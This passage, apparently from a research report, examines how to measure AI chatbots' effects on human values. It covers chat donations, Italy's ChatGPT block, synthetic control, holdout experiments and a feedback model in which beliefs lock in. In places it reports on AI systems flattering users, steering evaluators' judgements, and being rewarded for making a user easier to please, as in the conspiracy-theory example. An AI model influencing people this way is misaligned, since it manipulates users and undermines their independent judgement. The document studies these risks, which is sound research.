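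Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories and link each person's conversations to survey answers. In the European Union, people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect conversations from 300 users. Donors may not be typical users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, were more likely to donate their chats if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and it adjusted for this with a model of who donates. Sehgal and colleagues found little difference between donors and non-donors in how much they used ChatGPT, but they compared only established users. Even a complete ChatGPT history leaves out other chatbots, AI search summaries and everything that other people wrote with AI.

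Records also show that most conversations are about practical matters. Besides the 3.9% of conversations in which Zu found political content, Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their own experiment, the share was 3.2% of conversations. Users sent about 26 messages a week each in July 2025, according to OpenAI, so at 1.9% the average user would send about one such message every two weeks.

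This count probably misses many of the conversations that matter for people's values. The largest category in that analysis, at 28.8%, was practical guidance, which could include a father asking how to get his daughter to do as she is told. The answer might recommend firm rules or letting her decide for herself, and either would favour some values over others. About a third of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said a chatbot had played a role in a career change. A better measure of exposure would count the conversations in which answering involved a trade-off between values, whatever the topic.

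### Why non-users are a poor comparison

People who use AI and people who don't already differed before chatbots existed, so comparing their values can mislead. In the Pew survey, about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 or over never used chatbots, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many others cited privacy or inaccuracy. Someone who avoids chatbots because they distrust new things may well have cared more about tradition all along.

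Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for every difference between AI users and non-users. A panel that recorded people's values before 2022 is much better than adjustment alone, because researchers can compare later users and non-users who started with the same values. The Dutch panel mentioned earlier could allow this on a small scale. But two people who gave the same answers in 2020 may already have been moving in different directions, and the one becoming less traditional may have been quicker to try a chatbot.

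Spillover is a further problem that better matching cannot solve, because non-users still encounter AI-written text. Of 647 Americans surveyed in November 2024 for *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), 45.7% had used generative AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read AI search summaries, but only about half use chatbots, so at least a tenth must read the summaries without using a chatbot.

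The table shows how spillover can mislead a comparison, assuming that half the population uses AI and that the two groups were identical beforehand.

| Illustrative numbers | Effect on users | Effect on non-users | Users minus non-users | Effect on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | +4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Spillover as strong as direct use | +4 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Non-users react against AI | +2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |

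The comparison gives the same result in the first and third rows, although the population average rose in one case and did not change in the other. In the second row, the effect on the population is largest, but the comparison shows no effect. To measure spillover, researchers need to compare whole communities with different amounts of AI, as they did with television.

### Blocks, late launches and school rollouts

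The best-known interruption began on 31 March 2023, when the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned on 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the block to study company share values, and they point out that the reason for it was unrelated to economic conditions. It was also unrelated to any change in Italians' values, so the block meets the basic requirement of a natural experiment.

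Estimates of the effects of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block have been unstable, even for outcomes much easier to measure than values. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. A year later, in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 users. They found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, while less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two days. *Beyond Code* (2025), using a different sample and measure, found that developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately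 after the block.

Easter fell in the second week of the block, so the 2024 paper could compare only four working days before the block with four after it began. Many Italians also bypassed the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant. Both would make the measured effect smaller, as cheating does in studies that pay people to abstain. A study of values would have had a worse problem, because ChatGPT was only four months old in March 2023 and going without it for four weeks was unlikely to change anyone's values.

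Some countries have had no official access to ChatGPT for much longer. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Eritrea among them. These countries make poor comparisons because governments that restrict foreign chatbots also restrict newspapers and schools, and values there were probably already changing differently. China also has its own chatbots, so comparing it with Italy would mostly mean comparing two sets of chatbots.

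Language boundaries are more promising. Chatbots work less well in languages with little training text, and two neighbouring regions of one country may share laws and television but speak different languages at home. Researchers could compare how values changed in the two regions. However, people who speak a small language often speak the national one too, and can use a chatbot in that. Regions with their own language also tend to have their own politics, which could also explain a difference in values.

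When schools introduce a chatbot one year group at a time, they create a sharper boundary. Pupils born a few weeks apart can fall on either side of it and should otherwise be alike. But pupils without a school chatbot can use a free one. Suppose 95% of the older group and 80% of the younger group use chatbots, and that use lowers the value pupils place on obedience by 10 points. The two groups would differ by only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. Even with simple random samples, researchers would need about 17,400 pupils in each group to detect that reliably. Friends in different years also influence one another, which would narrow the gap further.

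Outages happen by accident and cut off all users at once, so they are useful for studying what people do without AI for an afternoon. They are too short for studying long-run changes in values. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found had nearly disappeared by the next task, so an outage might reveal a passing influence of that kind, but only if a survey happened to be running that day.

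As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a block, late launch, school rollout or outage to measure AI's effect on attitudes or values. The Italian studies measured code, productivity and share prices.

### Before and after ChatGPT's release

Other researchers treat ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment and look for sudden changes in what people write or say. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6,882,091 posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after the release on 30 November 2022 with the same six months a year earlier, which serve as the comparison population. They attribute any change after the release beyond that seen in the earlier year to ChatGPT.

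The study scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), according to whether its phrases were more common in Democrats' or Republicans' speeches in Congress. After the release, comments by liberal commenters moved left by 0.003 and those by conservative commenters moved right by the same amount. These shifts are tiny on the full scale, but most comments score close to zero, so they were enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile.

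The researchers then moved the supposed release date back by three weeks, six months and a year, and found no such polarisation at those dates. This test makes the November midterm elections an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out events after the release, such as a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution on 19 December.

The evidence that chatbots wrote some of the comments is weaker. The researchers used a program that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. The average comment scored 28.6%, but three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT existed, so the program must have misjudged many human comments. The researchers treated the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. Those comments tended to echo the view of the post they answered, which the researchers attribute to chatbots' tendency to agree with users.

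If that is right, part of the shift came from chatbots' wording and did not require anyone to change their mind. Wang and colleagues say that their results show a change in what people express on the platform, and that text alone cannot show a change in what those people believe.

Results based on the release date can also be fragile. Several studies reported that people asked fewer questions in online communities after ChatGPT's release, including a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot can answer with other communities. It estimated that posts rose by 5.1%, with a margin of error from a 3.4% fall to a rise of about 14%. The studies disagreed this much even though a count of posts is far easier to measure than a value.

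Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for AI's influence in speech, where people cannot paste in a chatbot's words. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts on science, technology and related topics, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They counted how often speakers used 20 words that chatbots overuse, such as "surpass", "boast" and "delve", and, for comparison, 87 synonyms that chatbots do not particularly favour.

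On average, the chatbots' favourite words became about 23% more common. The synonyms became about 3% more common, which was within the range of chance. Fourteen of the 20 favourite words became more common, but only five significantly so, and "realm" and "crucial" became significantly less common. One of the five was "align", which podcasters may have used more because they were discussing how to align AI with human values.

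The synonyms are a good control for general changes in how podcasters talk. But the 20 words came from earlier research, which chose them because they had spread in writing since ChatGPT's release, and many had been spreading before it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no counterfactual and that chatbots may have amplified a trend people had already started. They say stronger evidence would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI-written language they encounter. The podcasts' speakers are also probably more exposed to such language than most people. Even a proven effect on vocabulary would show only that people pick up habits from AI, since someone can say "surpass" more often without caring more about success.

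### Messages to ChatGPT after its updates

Qiu and colleagues came closest to studying values at scale. They analyzed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year and found that users' messages became less varied after updates to GPT. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts and pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

The researchers grouped similar concepts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, until a single tree held them all. Variety then depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree:

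diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / size of smallest shared cluster) / log(tree size)

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts, and the smallest cluster containing both "confession" and "baptism" has 100. The ratio is 100, so this pair scores 1 − log 100 / log 10,000 = 0.5. Two concepts that share no cluster smaller than the whole tree score 1. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Qiu and colleagues then used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend bends at a particular date. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day the website switched to a new version of GPT would suggest that the new version caused it. The table gives the results for concepts about morality, politics and religion.

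| Question | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Did variety fall over the year among messages to GPT-4? | Yes |
| Did it fall among messages to GPT-3.5? | No, it rose |
| Did the trend turn downwards at the three updates? | Yes, at all three |
| Did individual heavy users' messages become less varied after updates? | Probably, but the result falls just short of significance (p = 0.07) |

The results also depend on the measure of variety. At the last GPT-3.5 update, two other measures showed no clear change, and a third pointed towards more variety. Among heavy users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but the loss was statistically significant in only two.

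The assumption that other influences change gradually may be wrong. Zu used the same collection to study what happened when the Associated Press called the presidential election for Trump on 6 November 2024. American users' political messages abruptly became more opinionated and more extreme, while messages from other countries did not. News can therefore change the trend within a day. Zu could compare American users with users in other countries, but Qiu and colleagues had no comparison group that kept the old version of GPT. An update can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. If a new version is better at coding or homework, it may attract different people with different questions, and the messages will change even if nobody's values do.

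Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why variety fell. They suggest that companies run randomised trials, and that outsiders use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random half of consenting users.

### Building a comparison country

When one country takes up AI much faster than others, it may not closely resemble any other single country. Synthetic control combines several countries into one comparison. Researchers give the other countries non-negative weights that add up to 1, chosen so that the weighted average follows the exposed country as closely as possible in the years before AI. The same average afterwards estimates what would have happened there without AI.

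| Share who think obedience important (illustrative) | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed country | 50% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| Country A | 60% | 54% | 50% | 46% | 42% |
| Country B | 40% | 38% | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| Half A, half B | 50% | 46% | 44% | 40% | 37% |

The average of A and B matches the exposed country exactly up to 2022, though neither resembles it alone. The estimated effect in 2026 is 33 − 37 = −4 points. To judge whether that gap is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for every comparison country as if it had been the exposed one. With 20 comparison countries, the exposed country would have the largest gap of the 21 by chance about 5% of the time.

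The method works best with many observations from before the change. Kreitmeir and Raschky could apply it to Italy's ChatGPT block because they had daily data, which showed that Italians used more tools for getting round censorship. Value surveys provide far fewer observations. The World Values Survey has at most seven from before ChatGPT, and the European Social Survey about ten. With 30 countries to choose from and only seven surveys to match, a computer can nearly always find weights that fit well, partly by fitting sampling error. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how the countries would have moved afterwards.

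The method also needs comparison countries without much AI, and these are disappearing. If the comparison countries have half the exposure of the country being studied, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the estimate will be only half the true effect.

### What country comparisons can detect

Researchers with data from many countries can simply compare the average change in more exposed countries with the average change in less exposed ones. Suppose there are 20 of each and every country surveys 1,200 people before and after. Sampling alone gives each country's change a standard error of about 2.5 points, as calculated earlier. Each country also drifts for reasons of its own, such as a scandal, a recession or a new school curriculum. If this drift has a standard deviation of 3 points (an illustrative figure), the smallest effect that the comparison would detect 80% of the time is

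2.8 × √(2.5² + 3²) × √(2/20) = 3.5 points

Interviewing more people in each country reduces the sampling error of 2.5 points but not the 3-point standard deviation between countries. Even with unlimited respondents, the smallest detectable difference between two groups of 20 countries would be 2.8 × 3 × √(2/20) = 2.7 points. Adding countries therefore helps more than adding respondents.

| Countries in each group (illustrative) | 1,200 people per survey | Unlimited people |
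|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 46 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

The last row would use all 92 countries in the joint file of the World and European Values Surveys, so a larger comparison is hardly possible. These figures are optimistic because values in neighbouring countries tend to change in similar ways. If 20 countries behaved like 10 independent ones, the threshold would rise from 3.5 points to 4.9.

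The threshold applies to the difference between the two groups, and both use some AI. Suppose 60% of people use it in the more exposed countries and 30% in the less exposed ones. Without spillover, AI would have to move its users by about 12 points (3.5 / 0.3) to produce a 3.5-point gap between the groups. Fox News moved votes by about half a point across whole towns. A country comparison could therefore detect only a very large effect, and a result of zero would not rule out smaller effects that matter.

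Countries more exposed to AI also tend to be richer and younger, and more of their survey respondents may be using a chatbot to help answer the questions. Either difference could create a gap between more and less exposed countries even if AI had no effect on values.

### Holding people back on purpose

Accidents provide poor comparisons, so researchers could create a better one by keeping a randomly chosen group away from AI, or from a particular version of it. Such a holdout group differs from the experiments described earlier mainly in how long it lasts, which would have to be years for a study of values.

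Researchers can pay people to abstain from AI for short periods. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Among those assigned to abstain for two weeks who completed the final survey, 81% abstained fully, according to a browser extension and their own reports. A fifth of all participants had dropped out by then. A study lasting years would lose many more, probably including those who missed AI most, so its results would describe people who are content to live without it.

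A company can run a holdout more easily by leaving a random 1% of its users on an older model. Detecting an effect as small as Kalla's would take 9,800 people, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and the company would know exactly which version each person had used. But this design compares one version with another, so it cannot show what AI as a whole has done. Users may also switch to a rival's new model, which might have much the same influence as the one the company withheld. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 41% of American adults had used two or more chatbots. Companies also have reasons to retire old models, which cost money to run and may have security flaws.

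Neither design captures spillover, because the comparison group lives among everyone else. To measure it, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, such as schools or small towns. This greatly reduces precision because people in the same place resemble one another. The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of people questioned in each community and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 pupils per school and ρ = 0.05 (illustrative numbers), it is about 6. If 20 schools got a chatbot and 20 did not, the 4,000 pupils would give only as much precision as about 670 sampled independently, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 11 points. Questioning more pupils in each school would never reduce that minimum below about 10 points. With 200 schools on each side, it would be 3.4 points.

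There are good ethical objections to experiments that randomly assign access to AI. Bertomeu and colleagues thought it improbable that anyone would run an experiment that deprived businesses of a potentially important benefit, and this applies even more to pupils whose classmates use AI to learn. A fairer design uses a delay that would happen anyway. If an education ministry can supply a chatbot to only half its schools this year, it can choose them by lottery and supply the rest later. Parents and pupils would have to agree to the surveys, and the researchers would have to stop if one group were clearly being harmed. Randomly giving people chatbots designed to promote different values is harder to defend, because participants would need to be told beforehand, which could change how they respond.

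However, a lottery with a one-year delay can measure only the effect of getting the chatbot a year earlier, because the second half of the schools get it after that year. That effect can last, since Italian municipalities that received Berlusconi's channels a few years early still voted differently decades later, but researchers can't assume it will.

Zhao and colleagues warn that experiments which introduce people to AI will become harder as the number of non-users falls. Among American adults, that will take a while. In the Pew survey, about 70% of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. But these are mostly older people, whose values are probably the least likely to change, and studying them would reveal little about the young. Children are the only group that will keep supplying new users, since some reach the age of first use every year. They will already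 have grown up with AI-written text and with parents who consult chatbots, so a study of them could isolate only the effect of their own use. Even that would require researchers to record the children's values before they start using chatbots, so the work would have to begin in schools before chatbots arrive there.

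## When the AI has shaped the people who supply the evidence

In a hypothetical country in 2045, nearly everyone has consulted the same AI system for twenty years. Parents ask it what to do about a daughter who disobeys. The survey team uses it to choose topics and draft questions, and officials use it to interpret the results. In this extreme case, measurement could fail in three separate ways. There may be no unexposed group left for comparison, the meaning of the questions may change along with the values they measure, and the people who judge the results may have changed too.

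### Nobody left to compare with

Suppose the share of people in a country who think obedience is important has fallen by 20 percentage points, 12 of them because of AI (illustrative numbers). If every region uses AI equally, a comparison between regions would put AI's effect at zero, and a comparison over time would put it at 20 points.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an AI's influence as the difference between how people's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to specify in practice. It has almost no meaning in the imagined country, because switching the AI off in 2045 would not produce the society that would have existed without it.

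Records from before AI can show what people in a country valued in 2020, but not what the country would have valued in 2045 without AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) considers the usual remedies for data full of machine-written text, such as keeping older data, filtering out synthetic text and commissioning new writing from people. These remedies keep AI-written text out of the data, but AI may already have influenced the people who do the new writing.

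### An AI that learns from people it has influenced

The AI's picture of public opinion cannot serve as an independent check if the AI learned it from its users. The feedback model of Qiu and colleagues, introduced in the first section, shows how this can mislead users when they mistake their own opinions, repeated back by the AI, for new evidence.

In that model, λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If one user reports something with one unit of confidence, the AI gains λ₁ units, and each of the N − 1 users then gains λ₁λ₂. The confidence that comes back to the whole group after one round trip is therefore

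g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The group's borrowed confidence is multiplied by g again on the next round trip. The table shows what happens to one unit of confidence among four users when all the weights are 0.4 and when they are all 0.6.

| Illustrative numbers | g | After 1 round trip | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Weights of 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2.07 | 2.99 | 38 |

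When g is below 1, the echo dies away and new evidence eventually brings everyone to the truth. When g is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so whatever the group happened to believe early on outweighs everything it learns later. Beliefs then lock in, though the theorem does not establish how far from the truth.

Having hundreds of millions of users makes lock-in certain for a chatbot only if it gives each user the same weight however many there are, so that g grows with the number of users. If the AI instead averages its users' opinions, each user's weight is 1/(N − 1), and g equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than themselves, regardless of how many users there are. Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, but lock-in still requires the total to stay above 1.

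The model also leaves out rival AI systems, conversations between users, and people who notice the double counting. It concerns questions with a right answer, so only its feedback loop applies to values. For example, a chatbot might tell parents that most people now let children decide for themselves. Some parents would take this as a guide to what is reasonable, and the next version of the chatbot would learn from those parents.

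Qiu and colleagues also simulated arguments about opinions, using a language model to play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew only what those people had said. Their views bunched together near one extreme on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The instructions probably caused some of this, because they told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and the authority to choose one of the existing opinions.

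One remedy is to train models to discount reports that came from AI output. In the simulations in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), models trained this way drifted less. But this method requires a record of where each report came from, and people who picked up an idea from a chatbot years ago may sincerely think it is their own.

### Questions that move with the values

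Suppose a mother in 2025 says obedience is very important to her and expects her children to do as they are told nine times in ten. In 2045 another mother gives the same answer but expects obedience only five times in ten, because that now counts as strict. Their answers are the same even though the second mother values obedience less.

If AI moves a value by *d*, and the measuring instrument absorbs a share *k* of the movement, the survey reports

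reported change = *d*(1 − *k*)

This follows from the earlier formula for measurement invariance, in which the average answer is *a* + *b* × average value. If the average value moves by *d* while *a* moves the other way by *k* × *b* × *d*, the average answer changes by *b* × *d* × (1 − *k*). The formula above assumes *b* = 1.

| Real change (illustrative) | Share absorbed, *k* | Reported change |
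|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 7 points |
| 10 points | 0.9 | 1 point |
| 10 points | 1 | 0 |

A survey of 1,200 people per wave needs a change of about 7 points to detect it reliably, so it would no longer reliably detect this shift once *k* passed 0.3. When *k* is 1, no sample is large enough to detect it.

The formula also can't give the real change from the reported change alone. A reported change of 2 points could mean a real change of 2 with nothing absorbed, or a real change of 20 with nine-tenths absorbed. *k* can even be negative, in which case the instrument exaggerates the change. As explained earlier, tests of invariance can't reveal the problem if every question is affected equally.

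Researchers who evaluated workplace training met a similar problem in the 1970s. A manager might become a better listener during a course but rate her listening skills at 5 out of 7 both before and after, because the course also taught her how much good listening takes. The researchers called a real change "alpha", a change in how people use the scale "beta", and a change in people's idea of what they are rating "gamma". Few claims about national values meet the standard in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, that a researcher can claim alpha change only after ruling out the other two.

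AI could cause beta or gamma change directly. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a language model settles on one meaning of a vague word, that meaning can become the default. If millions of people ask chatbots what respect for parents requires, survey questions about respect may come to measure something different. The paper doesn't measure how common such risks are.

A value can also disappear from the questionnaire. If a survey team asks an AI which topics matter and the AI seldom mentions piety, the team may drop its question about piety, and later surveys then can't show that piety declined.

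### Judges who have moved too

People have to judge whether a change in values is large, important and welcome, and their judgements can drift even over a few weeks. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a person, appeared both times. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. But individuals were so inconsistent that a single rating had to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change of mind.

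Between the two rounds, the team adjusted an AI system to select ideas that fit the raters' first-round judgements. The AI's ideas then scored higher, but the gain disappeared once the team accounted for the change in the rating of the idea that appeared in both rounds. The experiment doesn't show that AI changed how the raters judged ideas, because they may just have got used to the form.

There is better evidence that AI can steer people whose job is to judge. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which evaluators screening ideas saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each one. When the recommendation came with a written rationale, evaluators followed rejections more often but were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The effect was strongest in borderline cases.

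People can learn to rely less on a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged when they got feedback after each conversation. Without feedback, their reliance did not change, and the assistants were as persuasive when they argued for false claims as for true ones. An official who asks an AI whether a fall in obedience is worrying gets no such feedback, because nothing that happens later will show that the answer was wrong.

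### Whose preferences count

Even a judge the AI could not influence would have to choose a standard. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, but if he did see them, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. If each exposure is scored by how he feels at the time, the first is worth −100 and each later one +100, so after three the total is +100 and the system has done well. If his original preferences are the standard, every exposure was a mistake.

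Most people side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can represent influence that most of us would welcome. For example, a shy man might dread joining a choir and later be glad that his assistant talked him into it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so we need some other basis for deciding which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences an AI should serve and find a flaw in each. Four of the rules matter most here.

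| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person had at the start | The AI may keep people as they are, even when they would have had good reasons to change |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI has an incentive to make people easier to please |
| Those the person would have had without AI | The AI can't help people improve on them, and nobody can observe them |
| All of them, so the AI may do only what every version of the person accepts | Often the only thing that qualifies is doing nothing |

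Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model from one person to a society's combined preferences, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose that in the imagined country, 60% of people in 2025 would have called a 20-point fall in obedience a loss, and 15% of people in 2045 do. Relying on the 2025 judgement favours the past, but the AI has helped shape the people who made the 2045 one.

If the measurements are sound, both sets of judges can still agree that obedience fell by 20 points and that AI caused 12 of them. But they have no neutral position from which to call the 12 points damage or progress, so an honest investigator would report both verdicts and the date of each. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people already manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory that settles the matter.

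### Testing the safeguards

Before people are exposed to the AI, researchers can record questions, answers and standards in a sealed baseline that nobody may alter later. Like the other possible safeguards, this addresses only some of the failures.

| Safeguard | No comparison group | Questions that move | Judges who have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed question bank | No help | Fixes topics and wording, though not meaning | No help |
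| Human-coded archive from before exposure | Shows where people started | Helps if it records what people meant | Preserves an older standard |
| Old model as a fixed coder | No help | Applies the same habits, but misreads new language | Helps with sorting answers only |
| Protected holdout group | Helps while it stays separate | Members may still read the questions the old way | Can provide a second jury |
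| Examining the AI's outputs | Shows a possible direction of influence, not its size | No help | Helps only against an older standard |

**Question banks.** Sealing a question stops a later team from dropping it, but its meaning can still change. The bank should therefore include concrete cases for people to rate. Suppose that in 2026 people rate the importance they give to obedience at 4.0 out of 6, and also give 4.0 to an invented family whose children do as they are told nine times in ten. In 2045 they still rate themselves at 4.0 but give the same family 4.8. The ordinary question shows no change, but their rating of themselves relative to the family has fallen by 0.8. The repeated idea in Zhang and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose. The method fails if people also come to read the description of the family differently.

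A bank sealed in 2026 also comes too late to hold answers from before ChatGPT. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar limit in testing how well language models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. The past is finite, they note, and it is too late to set aside a test that no model could have seen. Survey researchers can still collect and seal baseline answers from places where few people use AI and, as the previous section suggested, from children who have not started using it.

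**Human-coded archives** are most useful if they contain long answers in people's own words, including how they understood each question, because new coders can then recode the old answers. If coders in 2026 found a concern for obedience in 40% of interviews, and coders in 2045 find it in 30% of the same interviews (illustrative numbers), the 10-point drop reflects a change in the coders' standards. The archive can't show which group read the interviews correctly.

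Memory is a poor substitute for records made at the time. People tend to think earlier generations were kinder and more honest, although surveys from those years show little change. People who judge change from memory could blame AI for a decline that never happened. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked either to a model trained only on text from before 1930 or to a current one. Those who talked to the pre-1930 model came away with a less rosy view of the past.

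**Old models.** *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several series of models with fixed end dates, including yearly versions from 1999 to 2024 that each learned only from text available at the time. The 2021 version predates ChatGPT and never learns from later users, so it stays outside the feedback loop. It could classify answers from 2026 and 2045 in the same way, but like any archived model, it would handle newer slang poorly, and making it larger would not fix this.

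A model from 2021 is not a substitute for the people of 2021. Underwood and colleagues found that models trained only on historical text were best at recognising answers that fitted the period, but commercial models were better at writing them, and none was fully convincing. Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to a model from a past period doesn't establish what people of that time believed. Modern material can also leak in when developers teach a model trained on old text to hold a conversation. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, guarded against this by limiting the replies used in that training to words from their historical sources.

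A holdout group of people willing to live without AI for twenty years would not represent the whole country well, for the reasons given in the previous section. Its members could still help by explaining how they understand the survey questions, since AI has influenced them less.

**The AI's outputs.** Researchers can put the same questions to every version of a chatbot and keep the answers, without needing to find people who haven't been exposed to it. But they often judge a chatbot's slant by comparing it with current public opinion, and that fails in the imagined country. Suppose the AI favours independence over obedience 80% of the time in both 2025 and 2045, while the share of people who favour independence rises from 50% to 78%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 2, so the AI seems to have become more representative, although only the public has changed. Comparing the AI with the archived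 2025 figure in both years avoids this mistake. Even then, as with West German television, the AI's answers may not predict its effect on people's values.

### Schools, churches and television did this too

Every generation learned its standards from somebody. *Constructive Alignment* points out that democracies consider teaching fairness and tolerance a proper job for institutions, and the people who later judge those institutions are their former pupils. Historians can still describe how values changed when mass schooling arrived. On this view, AI shapes people's standards as teachers do, and it is unreasonable for an investigator to require judges whom AI has not influenced, because people have never judged their teachers independently of what they were taught.

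The usual reply is that AI differs from earlier institutions in reach, uniformity and speed. Reach is the weakest difference, since a medieval parish church reached nearly everyone in the village and often kept the records as well. Comparison was still possible because people elsewhere had a different church or a different kind of school.

The uniformity of AI's influence therefore matters more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that models trained to suit human preferences show far less variety in their concepts than human populations do. In the mathematical model of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a shared writing aid can reduce the variety of a population's language to a low level, while personalised aids can preserve it. Qiu and colleagues, however, think personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.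 Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno treat uniformity as something to measure, which depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on them. If Chinese and American systems give clearly different advice about children, researchers can still compare countries that use different systems with each other, though not with a world without AI.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno contrast printing, which changed public opinion over generations and left a partial record, with chatbots, which may change it within months or years through private conversations. When mass schooling spread, people who had grown up without it lived on for decades and could disagree with the new standards. An AI that people of every age adopt within a few years leaves fewer people outside its influence who could do the same. But a fast change is easier to detect because it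 bends a trend more sharply, provided that someone asked the relevant questions before it began.

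## Reaching a verdict: a worked example

An investigator may end up with a trend that bends after 2022, a comparison between countries and a few experiments, none of them decisive alone. Climate scientists have combined this kind of evidence for decades. They predict the effects of a suspected cause, then check whether those effects occurred.

### A pattern predicted in advance

In 1967 two climate modellers, Manabe and Wetherald, predicted that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) found both changes in satellite records from 1986 to 2022. Climate Lab Book's *Climate change* explains that a brighter sun would not have produced this combination. Climate scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint.

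Human influence on the climate is especially easy to detect in the middle and upper stratosphere. This region cooled by about 1.8 to 2.2°C, while natural variation accounted for no more than about 0.15°C, according to UCLA's *Stratospheric cooling*. Including data from this region made the human influence five times easier to distinguish from natural variation. Someone studying values should likewise look for measures on which AI's expected effect is large and ordinary change is small.

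Ecologists also use fingerprints. As the climate warms, many species spread towards the poles and disappear from the edge of their range nearest the equator. *Chapter 1* of the IPCC's 2021 assessment gives this as an example of how several independent lines of evidence can support attribution when more quantitative methods are unavailable.

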